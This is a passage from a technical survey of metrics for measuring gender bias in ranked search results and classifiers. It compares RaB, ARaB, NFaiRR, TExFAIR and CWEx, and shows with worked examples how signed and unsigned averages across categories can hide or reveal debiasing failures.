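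Under the Boolean version, a page with twenty uses of "he" and one of "she" counts as balanced, because each gender has a magnitude of 1. In the printed term-frequency formula, a word that appears once adds nothing, because log 1 = 0, and the value for an absent word is undefined, because zero has no logarithm. The calculations behind the published results may have used a slightly different formula, such as the logarithm of one plus the count.

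Rank Bias (RaB) and Average Rank Bias (ARaB) then combine the magnitudes:

RaB at cutoff t = mean male magnitude of the first t documents − mean female magnitude of the first t documents

ARaB at cutoff t = mean of RaB at cutoffs 1, 2, …, t

Rekabsaz and Schedl average either value over all queries. If each of the six items is a page that mentions only one gender, the Boolean RaB at each cutoff equals Bias@K. RaB at cutoff six is therefore zero, and ARaB is the mean of the Bias@K column, (1 + 1 + 0.33 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0)/6 = +0.51.

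ARaB is twice the exposure gap because it puts more weight on the top of the list. The first document enters all six averages and the sixth enters only one, so the first carries 41% of the total weight in ARaB and the sixth 3%, compared with 30% and 11% in the exposure gap. Both metrics show the list favouring the same gender, and they differ only in the assumed rate at which attention falls down the list.

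Rekabsaz and Schedl used these metrics to compare BM25, the older word-matching formula, with six neural rankers on their 1,765 gender-neutral queries. Some of their results for the top ten passages were:

| Ranker | RaB (frequency) | ARaB (frequency) | RaB (Boolean) | ARaB (Boolean) | Relevance (MRR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.192 |
| ConvKNRM | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.268 |
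| BERT-Base | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.342 |
| BERT-Large | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.353 |

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is higher when the first relevant passage appears nearer the top. The Boolean RaB is the easiest column to interpret. By this measure, the share of passages with male words exceeded the share with female words by 5.6 percentage points for BERT-Base, compared with 3.9 points for BM25.

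Every ranker leaned towards men on average. The neural rankers leaned further than BM25 in all but four of 96 comparisons by the paper's count, or all but five by its printed values. Four of the neural models had two versions, one starting from word representations learned earlier on other text and the other from random values. The version with learned representations was at least as biased as the other in 53 of 64 comparisons. Rekabsaz and Schedl concluded that neural rankers intensify gender bias. They tested rankers from 2020 and earlier, and later metrics reversed part of that conclusion even for models of that generation.

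### Rewarding neutral documents: NFaiRR

A list in which half the passages are only about men and half only about women could have a RaB of zero. Rekabsaz and colleagues wanted a stricter metric for socially sensitive queries. Their Normalized Fairness of Retrieval Results (NFaiRR) measures whether each document is neutral. They also expanded the word lists to 158 words per gender by adding first names.

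The neutrality of a document depends on how its gendered words divide between men and women:

neutrality = 1 − |male share − ½| − |female share − ½|

A document with six female words and four male ones scores 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. A document with words for only one gender scores 0. To reduce noise, documents with very few gendered words score 1 automatically. In the published experiments the limit was one word.

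The metric multiplies each document's neutrality by its exposure weight and adds up the products. It then divides this sum by the highest sum that any ordering of the candidate documents could produce. A score of 1 means that no other ordering of the candidates would score higher.

Suppose each page in the six-item example uses several words for one gender and none for the other. Every page then has a neutrality of 0. If the candidates include neutral pages, NFaiRR is 0, its worst possible value. A list of six male pages would get the same score. If every candidate has a neutrality of 0, NFaiRR is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

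NFaiRR gives different results from the other metrics because it measures how neutral each document is, not how balanced the list is. It adds up the scores of individual documents, so a page about women cannot offset a page about men. This can be reasonable for a query like "how important is a governor?", where a good answer doesn't need to mention gender, but it makes no sense for job applicants, because there are no gender-neutral versions of them to rank instead.

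### How far the early metrics agree

Klasnja, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *On the Characteristics of Ranking-based Gender Bias Measures*, asked whether the choice among these metrics matters in practice. They retrieved ten passages with BM25 for each of the 1,765 queries, then ordered the queries from most to least biased according to each of three metrics, NFaiRR and the two versions of ARaB. They cut each ordering into four equal groups and counted how many queries two metrics placed in the same group.

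Agreement was highest for the most and the least biased quarters of queries. In the two middle quarters, NFaiRR and the ARaB metrics overlapped on only about 50% of queries. Two unrelated orderings would overlap on 25%, so the metrics are related, but they place about half of the moderately biased queries in different quarters. A debiasing method could succeed on one metric and fail on another. Klasnja and colleagues note that papers on debiasing tend to report different subsets of the metrics, and they warn that such findings may not generalize.

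They also tested how much the metrics depend on the word lists. They started from the lists published with NFaiRR, which they count as 400 words, and kept a random 75%, 50% or 25% of them. With fewer words, the range of all three metrics shrank and the queries became harder to tell apart. This is expected, since a passage about "my uncle" looks neutral once "uncle" is missing from the list. NFaiRR was more sensitive to changes in the list overall, while the ARaB metrics were more prone to losing range.

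A shorter word list can make a ranker look less biased, so scores from before and after debiasing, or from different papers, are comparable only if they use the same list. A ranker debiased by training it to avoid documents with certain words could also score well on a metric that uses the same words, while still favouring men through other words.

In a third test, Klasnja and colleagues compared the metrics with the output of a program that sorts a text's words into psychological categories. All three metrics correlated most strongly with references to men. References to women came second for the ARaB metrics but were not among the top five for NFaiRR. The researchers suspect that NFaiRR is biased. Alternatively, BM25's results may contain more male words than female ones, which would make male words account for most of the variation in any such metric.

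Klasnja and colleagues state that positive ARaB values mean a lean towards men, but they print the formula as female minus male, as Afzali and colleagues later did. The earlier puzzle about signs is therefore more likely to come from a misprint in the formula than from a real change of direction.

### Balance across the list: TExFAIR

Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations*, set out to correct how NFaiRR treats balanced lists. They compare two sets of results for "who is the best football player". Every page in both sets is about only one gender, but the first set mixes pages about men and women more evenly. NFaiRR gives both sets a score of zero. The researchers also object to ARaB because it has no fixed upper limit and its values are hard to compare between queries.

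Their own metric, term exposure-based fairness (TExFAIR), looks at the gendered words of the whole list together. There are three steps:

1. For each document, divide the number of male words by the length of the document and multiply by the exposure weight of its rank. Do the same for female words.
2. Add up the results over the list to find what share of the exposure of all gendered words goes to male words and what share goes to female words.
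3. Calculate TExFAIR = 1 − (|male share − ½| + |female share − ½|) × D.

The factor D is the share of total exposure that goes to documents with at least one gendered word. Without it, a single document could decide the score. Suppose that five of six documents contain no gendered words and the one at rank five mentions only men. All of the gendered exposure is then male, so without D the score would be 0, the worst possible. That document has only 0.387/3.305 = 12% of the total exposure, so with D the score is 0.88.

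In the six-item example, every page is gendered and D is 1. If the pages are equally long and have the same number of gendered words, the male share is 62%, the female share is 38%, and TExFAIR is 0.75, which is one minus the size of the exposure gap. With real documents the two values can differ because TExFAIR accounts for how often gendered words occur, so a passage with one woman's name cannot offset a passage full of "he".

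The correlation between TExFAIR and NFaiRR for individual queries ranged from 0.34 to 0.55 across eleven rankers and two query sets. Abolghasemi and colleagues conclude that the two metrics measure different things. TExFAIR is the better choice if a mixture of pages about men and pages about women is acceptable, and NFaiRR is better if each page should be neutral, though both depend on word lists.

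Both also contradict the 2020 finding about neural rankers. On their 215 sensitive queries, Rekabsaz and colleagues found that BM25 and a related formula had the lowest NFaiRR scores and that all the neural rankers did significantly better. The change of queries does not seem to explain the reversal, because Abolghasemi and colleagues found the same thing on the 2020 queries. BM25 had an NFaiRR of 0.723, while ten neural rankers scored between 0.770 and 0.799. BM25 also had the lowest TExFAIR score, though one of the ten neural rankers was not significantly better.

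The results can all be true because RaB and ARaB keep the sign of each query's gap. Suppose an old ranker returns five male and five neutral passages for one query, and five female and five neutral passages for another. Its average RaB is zero, because +0.5 and −0.5 cancel. A newer ranker returns two male and eight neutral passages for both queries. Its average RaB is +0.2, which looks worse, but 80% of its passages are neutral, compared with 50% for the old one. It isn't possible to tell from the published averages whether BM25 behaved like the old ranker. The studies also used different word lists and some different models. Rekabsaz and colleagues attribute BM25's low score to noisier results.

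Even a correct measure of gender balance in a list may not show how far the ranker itself favours one gender. Abolghasemi and colleagues swapped the gendered words throughout the collection, so that "he" became "she" and "son" became "daughter", and ran four of the rankers again. They compared the old and new results using rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical lists. On the sensitive queries, BM25 scored 0.973 and the BERT re-ranker 0.951. BM25 had the least balanced lists, yet its rankings changed least when the words were swapped. The differences are small, and swapping words leaves other associations in place, such as any link a model has learned between "nurse" and women.

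### Gender labels from a language model: CWEx

Word lists also fail on ordinary sentences. *Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage about a nine-year-old patient who came to a clinic with "his mother", who had trouble managing her son's hair. The male and female words balance, so NFaiRR's neutrality score is 1, even though the passage is about a boy. The language model used in the paper labelled it male.

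The study had five language models label documents as male, female or neutral, and compared their labels with human ones on Grep-BiasIR and on 893 search passages that crowd workers had labelled for the study. It reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Source of labels | Grep-BiasIR | Search passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked to give its reasoning | 0.86 | 0.46 |
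| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given one example | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| NFaiRR's neutrality score | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The paper reports improvements of 58.77% and 18.51% for the best language models, but these figures are differences in kappa multiplied by 100, not relative improvements. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the word lists, because Mousavian and colleagues treated every document with a neutrality below 1 as biased, whereas NFaiRR gives partial credit.

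The labels are less reliable on real passages than on Grep-BiasIR. The best model agreed with the human label for 82% of the search passages, but 71% of those passages were neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have scored 71%. The crowd workers agreed with each other only moderately, which limits how well any model can do. Some models also made more mistakes with one gender than the other. On Grep-BiasIR documents with stereotypes, Mixtral was right for 76% of those about men and 63% of those about women. Unequal errors could create a gap where none exists or hide a real one. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may label more accurately, but an evaluator should still check a sample of the labels for each gender separately.

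The metric built on these labels is Class-wise Weighted Exposure (CWEx):

CWEx = α × neutral exposure − (1 − α) × |male exposure − female exposure|

Each exposure is a share of the total exposure in the list. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much neutral documents count relative to the balance between men and women. In the six-item example, the neutral exposure is 0 and the difference between male and female exposure is 0.25, so with α = 0.5 CWEx is −0.12. Six male pages would score −0.5 and six neutral pages +0.5. Unlike NFaiRR, CWEx therefore scores a mixed list higher than an all-male one, though it still gives its best score to neutral content.

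The choice of α can decide which ranker looks fairest. Mousavian and colleagues compared four rankers on 20 of the 2020 queries, using human labels:

| Ranker | CWEx, α = 0.2 | CWEx, α = 0.5 | CWEx, α = 0.7 | NFaiRR | Reported exposure difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | −0.137 | 0.093 | 0.246 | 0.878 | 0.035 |
| BERT (Large) | −0.092 | 0.165 | **0.337** | 0.922 | **0.009** |
| MiniLM | **−0.080** | **0.170** | 0.336 | 0.915 | 0.034 |
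| TinyBERT | −0.111 | 0.155 | 0.332 | **0.926** | 0.012 |

MiniLM is the fairest ranker for two values of α and BERT for the third, while TinyBERT scores best on NFaiRR. Some of these margins are very small, and twenty queries are too few to rank the three neural models with confidence. Mousavian and colleagues say that the right α depends on the application, so an evaluator can fix α in advance or report neutral exposure and the exposure gap separately.

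### Which metrics keep the direction of the gap

Exchanging men and women in the six-item list shows which metrics record who has the advantage.

| Metric | male, male, female, male, female, female | female, female, male, female, male, male | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias@3 | +0.33 | −0.33 | kept |
| Men's Skew@3 | +0.29 | −0.41 | kept |
| Exposure gap | +0.25 | −0.25 | kept |
| ARaB (Boolean) | +0.51 | −0.51 | kept |
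| MaxSkew@3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | lost |
| NDKL | 0.37 | 0.37 | lost |
| NFaiRR | 0 | 0 | lost |
| TExFAIR | 0.75 | 0.75 | lost |
| CWEx (α = 0.5) | −0.12 | −0.12 | lost |

RaB also shows the direction of the imbalance, although its value at cutoff six is zero for both lists. The minus sign in CWEx means only that the imbalance outweighs the neutral content, whichever gender is favoured. Schumacher and colleagues prove, for several families of metrics, that exposure differences and ratios always show which group is at a disadvantage, while metrics that take absolute differences or divergences, including close relatives of NDKL and TExFAIR, do not.

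Unsigned metrics can fail to show that a debiasing method has overshot. If the method turned the first list into the second, MaxSkew, NDKL and TExFAIR would not change, but the exposure gap would go from +0.25 to −0.25. However, if half of the queries produced the first list and half the second, the average exposure gap would be zero, while the unsigned metrics would still show an imbalance.

*VISOGENDER* reports a case in which opposite biases appear to cancel out in the average. Hall and colleagues gave six image-search models neutral captions such as "the doctor and their patient" and had them rank photographs from 23 occupations, with equal numbers of people whom annotators perceived as masculine and feminine. The average Bias@10 was +0.16 for CLIP and 0.00 for SLIP, but their average MaxSkew@10 was similar, at 0.18 and 0.17. The typical list was split roughly six to four for both models.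 CLIP's lists tended to favour men, while SLIP's favoured men for some occupations and women for others.

SLIP's result does not prove that it has opposite biases in different occupations, because chance alone also produces a positive MaxSkew@10. In the set with two people, each occupation has ten masculine and ten feminine photographs. If those twenty were ranked at random, the average MaxSkew@10 would be about 0.15, because a random top ten is usually uneven. Unsigned metrics count every accidental imbalance as a positive number, so averaging over more queries does not remove the effect. In signed metrics, accidental imbalances in opposite directions cancel, as real ones do.

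Unsigned metrics can also look steadier than they are. In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) studied how image-search models rank faces for captions such as "a photo of a good person". They rejected an older test of word associations because its score changed sign between two sets of photographs and after small changes in wording. They preferred MaxSkew and NDKL, which gave more consistent results. Part of that consistency is automatic, since neither metric can change sign when the target is one half.

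A signed and an unsigned average can appear side by side in one table without a label. In the comparison of the four rankers above, the CWEx values for BERT at α = 0.2 and α = 0.5 imply an average neutral exposure of 0.59 and an average difference between male and female exposure of 0.26. The value at α = 0.7 confirms this. Yet the column for the exposure difference gives 0.009. This is probably because CWEx removes the sign of each query's difference before averaging, while the separate column averages male and female exposure over all 20 queries before taking the difference, so that opposite gaps cancel.

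The same calculation gives differences of 0.29 for BM25, 0.25 for MiniLM and 0.29 for TinyBERT. Mousavian and colleagues call BERT the fairest of the four when only the gap between men and women is considered. Judged by the average size of the gap per query, MiniLM is slightly fairer than BERT, and all four are far from balanced.

Evaluators should therefore store a signed gap, such as the exposure gap, for each query, even when the final report uses an unsigned metric. They cannot recover the sign later from a MaxSkew or NDKL value.

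## Turning many gaps into one number

An evaluator who has a signed gap for each test category usually wants one figure for the whole ranker. There are several ways to calculate it, and they can lead to different conclusions about whether debiasing has worked.

### Four summaries of the same gaps

Take n test categories with gaps g₁, g₂, …, gₙ. The four summaries are:

signed average = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

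mean absolute gap = (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) / n

root mean square gap = √[(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) / n]

worst-category gap = the largest of |g₁|, |g₂|, …, |gₙ|

Here they are for an invented debiasing result, in percentage points:

| | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Career | +20 | +35 |
| Cognitive capabilities | +10 | −5 |
| Child care | −10 | −35 |
| Physical capabilities | +20 | +5 |
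| **Signed average** | 10 | 0 |
| **Mean absolute gap** | 15 | 20 |
| **Root mean square gap** | 15.8 | 25 |
| **Worst-category gap** | 20 | 35 |

After debiasing, the ranker favours men more strongly in career and women more strongly in child care. The gaps in these two categories grew by a total of 40 points, while the gaps in cognitive and physical capabilities shrank by a total of 20. The signed average is now zero, which would indicate no bias, but the other three summaries have all risen.

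For any set of gaps, the four summaries stand in the same order:

|signed average| ≤ mean absolute gap ≤ root mean square gap ≤ worst-category gap

The signed average cannot be larger in size than the mean absolute gap, because gaps of opposite sign cancel in the signed average. The two are equal in size if no gaps have opposite signs. The root mean square gap is at least as large as the mean absolute gap, because their squares differ by the variance of the absolute gaps, which is never negative. The root mean square gap cannot be larger than the size of the worst gap, because the average of the squared gaps cannot exceed the largest of them.

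This order lets readers work out limits from an incomplete report. If the signed average is 8 points, the mean absolute gap is at least 8 points and could be far larger. If the root mean square gap is 10 points over seven categories, the worst gap is between 10 and about 26 points. The upper limit is 10 × √7, which applies when one category has all of the bias.

A second relation explains what went wrong in the example:

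(root mean square gap)² = (signed average)² + variance of the gaps across categories

The mean squared gap equals the square of the signed average plus the variance, which is the mean squared distance of the gaps from that average. This gives 250 = 100 + 150 before debiasing and 625 = 0 + 625 afterwards. The categories' shared lean is gone, but the variance between them has more than quadrupled.

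A method that shifts every category by the same amount changes the signed average but not the variance. Subtracting 10 points from each of the original gaps would give +10, 0, −20 and +10. The signed average would again be zero, but this time the mean absolute gap would fall from 15 to 10 and the root mean square gap from 15.8 to 12.2, while the worst gap would stay at 20. A signed average of zero can therefore result from either a real improvement or a serious deterioration.

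Debiasing can also leave searches skewed toward the same gender. In *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval*, Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used the model CLIP to search for images of people in 45 occupations, then applied an earlier debiasing method that discards the parts of CLIP's representations most closely tied to gender. The average size of the gap fell from 0.62 to 0.38, on a scale where 1 means that all the images show one gender. Most of the remaining gaps were close to 0.4, the imbalance of the image collection itself. Kong and colleagues' own method, which picks the best-matching male and female images in pairs, reduced the average to between 0.06 and 0.14 when software identified the gender in each image, and to zero with human labels.

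### One large gap or several small ones

One ranker can have a smaller mean absolute gap than another but a larger worst-category gap, even when all the gaps have the same sign. Suppose ranker A has a gap of 10 points in each of four categories, while ranker B has no gap in three of them and a gap of 32 points in the fourth. B's mean absolute gap is 8 points, which is lower than A's 10, although its worst-category gap is more than three times as large.

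| | Ranker A: 10, 10, 10, 10 | Ranker B: 0, 0, 0, 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed average | 10 | 8 |
| Mean absolute gap | 10 | 8 |
| Root mean square gap | 10 | 16 |
| Worst-category gap | 10 | 32 |

B is better by the mean absolute gap and worse by the root mean square and worst-category gaps. If each point of gap does the same harm wherever it occurs, B does less harm in total. But a woman who applies for jobs in the fourth category gets no benefit from B's fairness in the other three. If large gaps do disproportionate harm, for instance because they push people below a cutoff, A is the better ranker.

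Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, show that the three unsigned summaries belong to one family, the generalized mean. Applied to gaps, its formula is

generalized mean = [(|g₁|^p + |g₂|^p + … + |gₙ|^p) / n]^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much extra weight larger gaps get. Setting p = 1 gives the mean absolute gap, p = 2 gives the root mean square gap, and as p grows the result approaches the worst-category gap. No value of p gives the signed average, because the formula accepts only positive values. For ranker A, the generalized mean is 10 for every p. For ranker B, it is 32 / 4^(1/p), which exceeds 10 once p is above about 1.2. Giving larger gaps slightly more weight is therefore enough to make A the better ranker.

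The root mean square gap became common in research on classifiers, which sort items into classes instead of ranking them. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, trained a classifier to predict occupations from online biographies. For each occupation, they compared the share of men the classifier identified correctly with the share of women. They chose the root mean square because they cared more about reducing large gaps, and they added the maximum gap for worst-case analysis. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, later reported the root mean square gap because the debiasing studies they compared themselves with had used it.

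Romanov and colleagues debiased their classifier with a training penalty that discouraged it from linking a person's occupation to their name. One version of the penalty compared clusters of similar names, and the other used the covariance between names and predictions. At the stronger of two settings, the gender gaps were:

| Biographies | Debiasing | Root mean square gap | Maximum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
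| Original | none | 0.173 | 0.511 |
| Original | cluster penalty | 0.165 | 0.486 |
| Original | covariance penalty | 0.169 | 0.512 |
| Names and pronouns removed | none | 0.111 | 0.385 |
| Names and pronouns removed | cluster penalty | 0.112 | 0.395 |
| Names and pronouns removed | covariance penalty | 0.108 | 0.387 |

With the covariance penalty, the root mean square gap fell in both sets of biographies while the maximum gap rose. These changes are no larger than 0.004 and come from averages over only four training runs, so they may be noise. The difference between the root mean square and the maximum matters more, because a reader who saw only the first root mean square gap, 0.173, would not guess that one occupation had a gap of about 51 percentage points. Han and colleagues count 28 occupations in this dataset. A single gap of 0.511 would then supply roughly 31% of the sum of squares,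 but averaging over all 28 occupations would still reduce the root mean square to about a third of the maximum.

Both summaries carry over to ranking if test categories replace occupations. The classification gap counts only people who have the occupation, so a difference in qualifications between the men and women in the data doesn't directly affect it. This restriction is worth keeping for a ranker, where the closest equivalent is a gap that compares only relevant documents or qualified applicants.

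### When to remove the signs

Han and colleagues describe a two-step calculation for classifiers. It starts from a table with a row for each class, such as an occupation, and a column for each group of people. Each cell holds a score, such as the share of female surgeons whom the classifier correctly labels as surgeons. The first step, group-wise aggregation, turns each row into one measure of disparity. The second step, class-wise aggregation, averages these disparities over the rows. All the gap-based methods in their survey remove the sign of the gaps in the first step, so a gap that favours men in one class cannot cancel a gap that favours women in another.

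Even with only two groups, the size of the gap depends on the formula. If men score 70% and women 50%, the difference between them is 20 points. But one common method averages each group's distance from the overall mean, which for two groups is always half the difference, here 10 points. Two papers, one using each method, could therefore report gaps that differ by a factor of two for the same classifier.

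Han and colleagues tested their framework only on classification, although they expect it to work for other tasks with discrete outcomes. Ranking adds a level of averaging, because each test category contains several queries. The evaluator can remove the sign from each query's gap, from each category's average, or only from the overall average. Suppose a small test has two career queries with gaps of +30 and −10, and two child care queries with gaps of +10 and −30.

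| Signs removed | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For each query | (30 + 10 + 10 + 30) / 4 | 20 |
| For each category | (10 + 10) / 2 | 10 |
| At the end | \|10 − 10\| / 2 | 0 |

Removing the signs earlier either leaves the result unchanged or makes it larger. The figure of 20 includes differences between queries on the same topic, some of which may be chance, while zero leaves out the contrast between career and child care. To find out whether a ranker treats topics differently, an evaluator should therefore average the signed gaps within each category before removing the signs.

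*Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to systems that recommend items, such as job advertisements, to individual users. It defines six measures, all of which square the difference between the exposure an item gets and the exposure it should get. The measures differ in how much they average over users or items before squaring. For example, suppose two women and two men should each see a well-paid job with a probability of 0.5. System A shows it with a probability of 0.9 to one woman and one man, and 0.1 to the other two. System B shows it with a probability of 0.9 to both men and 0.1 to both women.

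Squaring each person's difference first gives 0.16 for both system A and system B, so this measure doesn't distinguish them. Averaging within each gender before squaring gives 0 for A and 0.16 for B, correctly showing that only B treats men and women differently. Averaging over all four people before squaring gives 0 for both. Averaging before squaring helps because it removes individual differences unrelated to gender, but averaging men and women together also removes the bias.

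It is easy to take absolute values too late without noticing. Suppose a report averages the male preference share over all categories, does the same for the female share, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a signed average, because the difference between two averages equals the average of the differences. If the debiased ranker in the first example never puts a neutral version first, its male shares are 67.5%, 47.5%, 32.5% and 52.5%. These average 50%, as do the female shares, so the difference is 0, and taking its absolute value doesn't recover the 35-point gaps.

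Pooling the results of several queries also lets opposite gaps cancel, even with metrics that are normally unsigned. Suppose one query returns only male results and another returns the same number of female ones. With a target of one half, MaxSkew, which measures how far the over-represented gender exceeds its target share, is 0.69 for each query, so the average is also 0.69. But if the evaluator pools the two lists before calculating MaxSkew, the result is zero.

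A metric's name often doesn't show which calculation it uses. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) expressed 22 published metrics in a common notation. Eight compare groups by their absolute difference, six by their signed difference, and the rest by other comparisons, such as ratios. Two metrics have almost the same name, "TPR Gap" and "TPR Difference" (TPR is the true positive rate), but only "TPR Difference" keeps the sign.

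Image search has a similar pair of metrics. *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) defines a version of Bias@K that keeps the sign to show the direction of the skew. Kong and colleagues remove the sign for each query before averaging and call the result AbsBias@K. They report AbsBias@K for the occupation searches above but the signed Bias@K for two collections of everyday photographs, to match earlier work. In one of those tests, their method cut Bias@10 from 0.265 to 0.108. The mean absolute gap can't be smaller than the signed average, so it was at least 0.265 before and at least 0.108 afterwards. The mean absolute gap probably fell too, because the method chooses images in male–female pairs, but the two signed averages aren't enough to prove it.

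### Equal weight for categories or for queries

The formulas so far weight every category equally, an approach known in classification research as macro-averaging. An evaluator can instead weight every query equally, so categories with more queries have more influence.

Suppose the four categories in the first example have the same sizes as in Grep-BiasIR, the paired test set described earlier, with 20 queries for career, 12 for cognitive capabilities, 14 for child care and 19 for physical capabilities. With equal weight per query, the signed average falls from 11.7 to 3.8 instead of from 10 to 0, so the zero was partly due to the choice of weights. The mean absolute gap rises from 16.0 to 20.7, which still shows that the ranker got worse.

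The choice of weights can change the sign of an average of signed gaps. If one category has 23 queries and a gap of +12, and another has 12 queries and a gap of −20, the average is −4 when categories are weighted equally and about +1 when queries are weighted equally. The worst-category gap is 20 in absolute value either way, because it doesn't use weights.

Weighting every query equally gives the gap for the average query in the test set. Evaluators rarely want this number, because the size of a category usually reflects how many queries the test set's creators wrote or found, not how often people search for the topic. To estimate what users experience, an evaluator should weight queries by search traffic. Wu and colleagues allow a similar weighting in recommendation, where popular items and frequent users can count more. But with traffic weights, a rarely searched topic may barely affect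 the average, even if its gap is very large. Weighting every category equally avoids this and suits an evaluator who considers every topic equally important.

Han and colleagues point out that many studies of yes-or-no classifiers count only the favourable outcome, which gives that class all the weight. A hiring study that reports only the career category does the same. Their formula for weighted averages uses weights that add up to 1 but still divides the sum by n. With equal weights and p = 1, this would make the average over four categories a quarter of its true size. Leaving out the division corrects the error.

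### When opposite gaps should cancel

In some systems, letting gaps cancel is right. A single ranking cannot give two equally good applicants equal attention. Under the logarithmic exposure weights from the previous section, the applicant in first place gets 61% of the attention and the other gets 39%. If they swap places in the next search, each averages 50% over the two searches.

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, call this amortized fairness. Over a series of rankings, each person's total attention should be proportional to their total relevance. They scale attention and relevance so that each adds up to 1 within a ranking, and then calculate

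unfairness = sum over people of |total attention − total relevance|

The measure computes each person's totals over all the rankings, then takes one absolute value per person. The two searches above therefore have a combined unfairness of zero, although each has an unfairness of 0.23 on its own.

This kind of compensation takes time. Biega and colleagues simulated 100 equally relevant people in a system where only the top result gets any attention. Unfairness returned to zero once every 100 rankings, after each person had been first exactly once. With 3,944 Airbnb listings from Boston, unfairness came close to zero about once every 3,944 rankings under methods that were free to reorder the results. Compensation takes even longer for people who appear in few rankings. Someone looking for a job this month may stop looking before they are ranked first.

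Amortized fairness is reasonable when the same people gain and lose. The signed average over test categories doesn't meet this condition because it treats all men as one group and all women as another. If a ranker favours men by 20 points in searches for engineers and women by 20 points in searches for nurses, the female engineers who lose places are not the female nurses who gain them. Biega and colleagues note that fairness to every individual guarantees fairness to groups, but this example shows that the reverse isn't true.

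For representational harm, cancelling makes even less sense, because opposite gaps in career and child care reinforce the same stereotype.

Compensation can also fail for the same person if the searches differ in value. Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Query*, object that earlier work on amortized fairness assumes all attention is beneficial. Suppose a man and a woman are equally relevant to two searches, one for recommended doctors and one for doctors with many complaints. If he ranks first for recommendations and she ranks first for complaints, they get equal total attention, but more of hers is harmful.

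Balagopalan and colleagues correct for this by multiplying attention and relevance by the query's polarity, for example +1 for a favourable query and −1 for an unfavourable one. The woman's total attention is then 0.39 − 0.61, which gives −0.23 when calculated from the unrounded values, and the man's is +0.23. Both totals should be zero, because each person's relevance is the same in both searches. Balagopalan and colleagues call it "fairwashing" when rankings look fairer than they are because the measure ignores polarity, and they found it especially in metrics for groups.

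They also object to adding up unfairness over people, since the total can be modest even when the system treats a few people very badly. The choice between rankers A and B raised the same problem for categories. On data about doctors from the rating site RateMDs, the method of Biega and colleagues, which minimizes the sum, reduced the largest individual discrepancy by 28%, while a method that minimizes the largest discrepancy reduced it by 70%. The method of Biega and colleagues did better on the sum, however. Who benefits from debiasing can therefore depend on which summary engineers choose to minimize.

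### Which summary answers which question

| Question | Summary |
|---|---|
| Which gender does the ranker favour overall? | Signed average |
| How large is the average gap, whichever gender it favours? | Mean absolute gap |
| How large are the gaps if big ones should count for more? | Root mean square gap |
| How large is the gap in the topic with the most bias? | Worst-category gap |
| How much do the gaps differ between topics? | Standard deviation, √[(root mean square gap)² − (signed average)²] |
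| Do the same people's gains and losses even out over time? | Amortized unfairness, adjusted for the value of each query |

A fall in the signed average supports only the claim that the ranker leans less towards one gender overall. An evaluator needs one of the unsigned summaries to claim that debiasing has reduced bias across topics, and needs the worst-category gap to claim that no topic has a large gap.

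None of these figures shows whether the gaps follow existing gender imbalances. Orgad and Belinkov tested this for occupations by correlating each occupation's gap with the share of women in its training data. In one experiment, their debiasing method left the root mean square gap almost unchanged, at 0.137 compared with 0.136, but the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.69, so the gaps matched the imbalance in the training data less closely.

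Han and colleagues recommend that researchers state how they combined groups and classes, explain why, and publish the underlying counts so that others can calculate different summaries. For the occupation data, that means about 3,000 numbers. For a ranker with seven test categories, the signed gap and number of queries for each category are enough to calculate all four summaries with either weighting.

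## Choosing the test categories and queries

Every average in the previous section depends on which test categories the evaluator includes, so the same debiasing method can appear to succeed with one list of categories and fail with another.

### How one category moves the average

Suppose a test has C categories and a signed average of A, so the gaps add up to C × A. Removing category k, which has gap gₖ, leaves a total of C × A − gₖ spread over C − 1 categories. Dividing and then subtracting the old average gives

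change in the signed average = (A − gₖ) / (C − 1)

Removing a category moves the average gap away from that category's gap. Dropping a category that favours women more than average therefore makes the ranker look more favourable to men. The change is largest when the dropped category's gap is far from the average and the test has few categories.

Here is the invented debiasing result from the previous section again, with each of its four categories left out in turn:

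| Category left out | Signed average before | Signed average after |
|---|---|---|
| None | +10 | 0 |
| Career | +6.7 | −11.7 |
| Cognitive capabilities | +10 | +1.7 |
| Child care | +16.7 | +11.7 |
| Physical capabilities | +6.7 | −1.7 |

The ranker is the same in every row. With all four categories, debiasing appears to have removed the gap, but without child care it appears to have removed less than a third of it. Without career, the gap has changed direction and grown.

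The formula also works for the mean absolute gap if we replace A and gₖ with their unsigned equivalents. Unsigned averages prevent cancellation, but an evaluator can still lower them by adding categories with no gap. Adding four such categories would halve the mean absolute gap after debiasing from 20 points to 10. The worst-category gap would stay at 35, because adding categories can never lower it.

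### Balanced and one-sided lists

A list with equal numbers of male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped categories sounds fair, but it is the kind of list in which gaps are most likely to cancel. Suppose a ranker has a general lean b, which is the same in every category, and a stereotype effect s, which raises the gap in male-stereotyped categories and lowers it by the same amount in female-stereotyped ones. With m categories of the first kind and f of the second,

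signed average = b + s × (m − f) / (m + f)

When m equals f, the second term is zero however large s is. If b is +2 points and s is 20, every male-stereotyped category has a gap of +22 and every female-stereotyped one has a gap of −18, but the average gap is +2.

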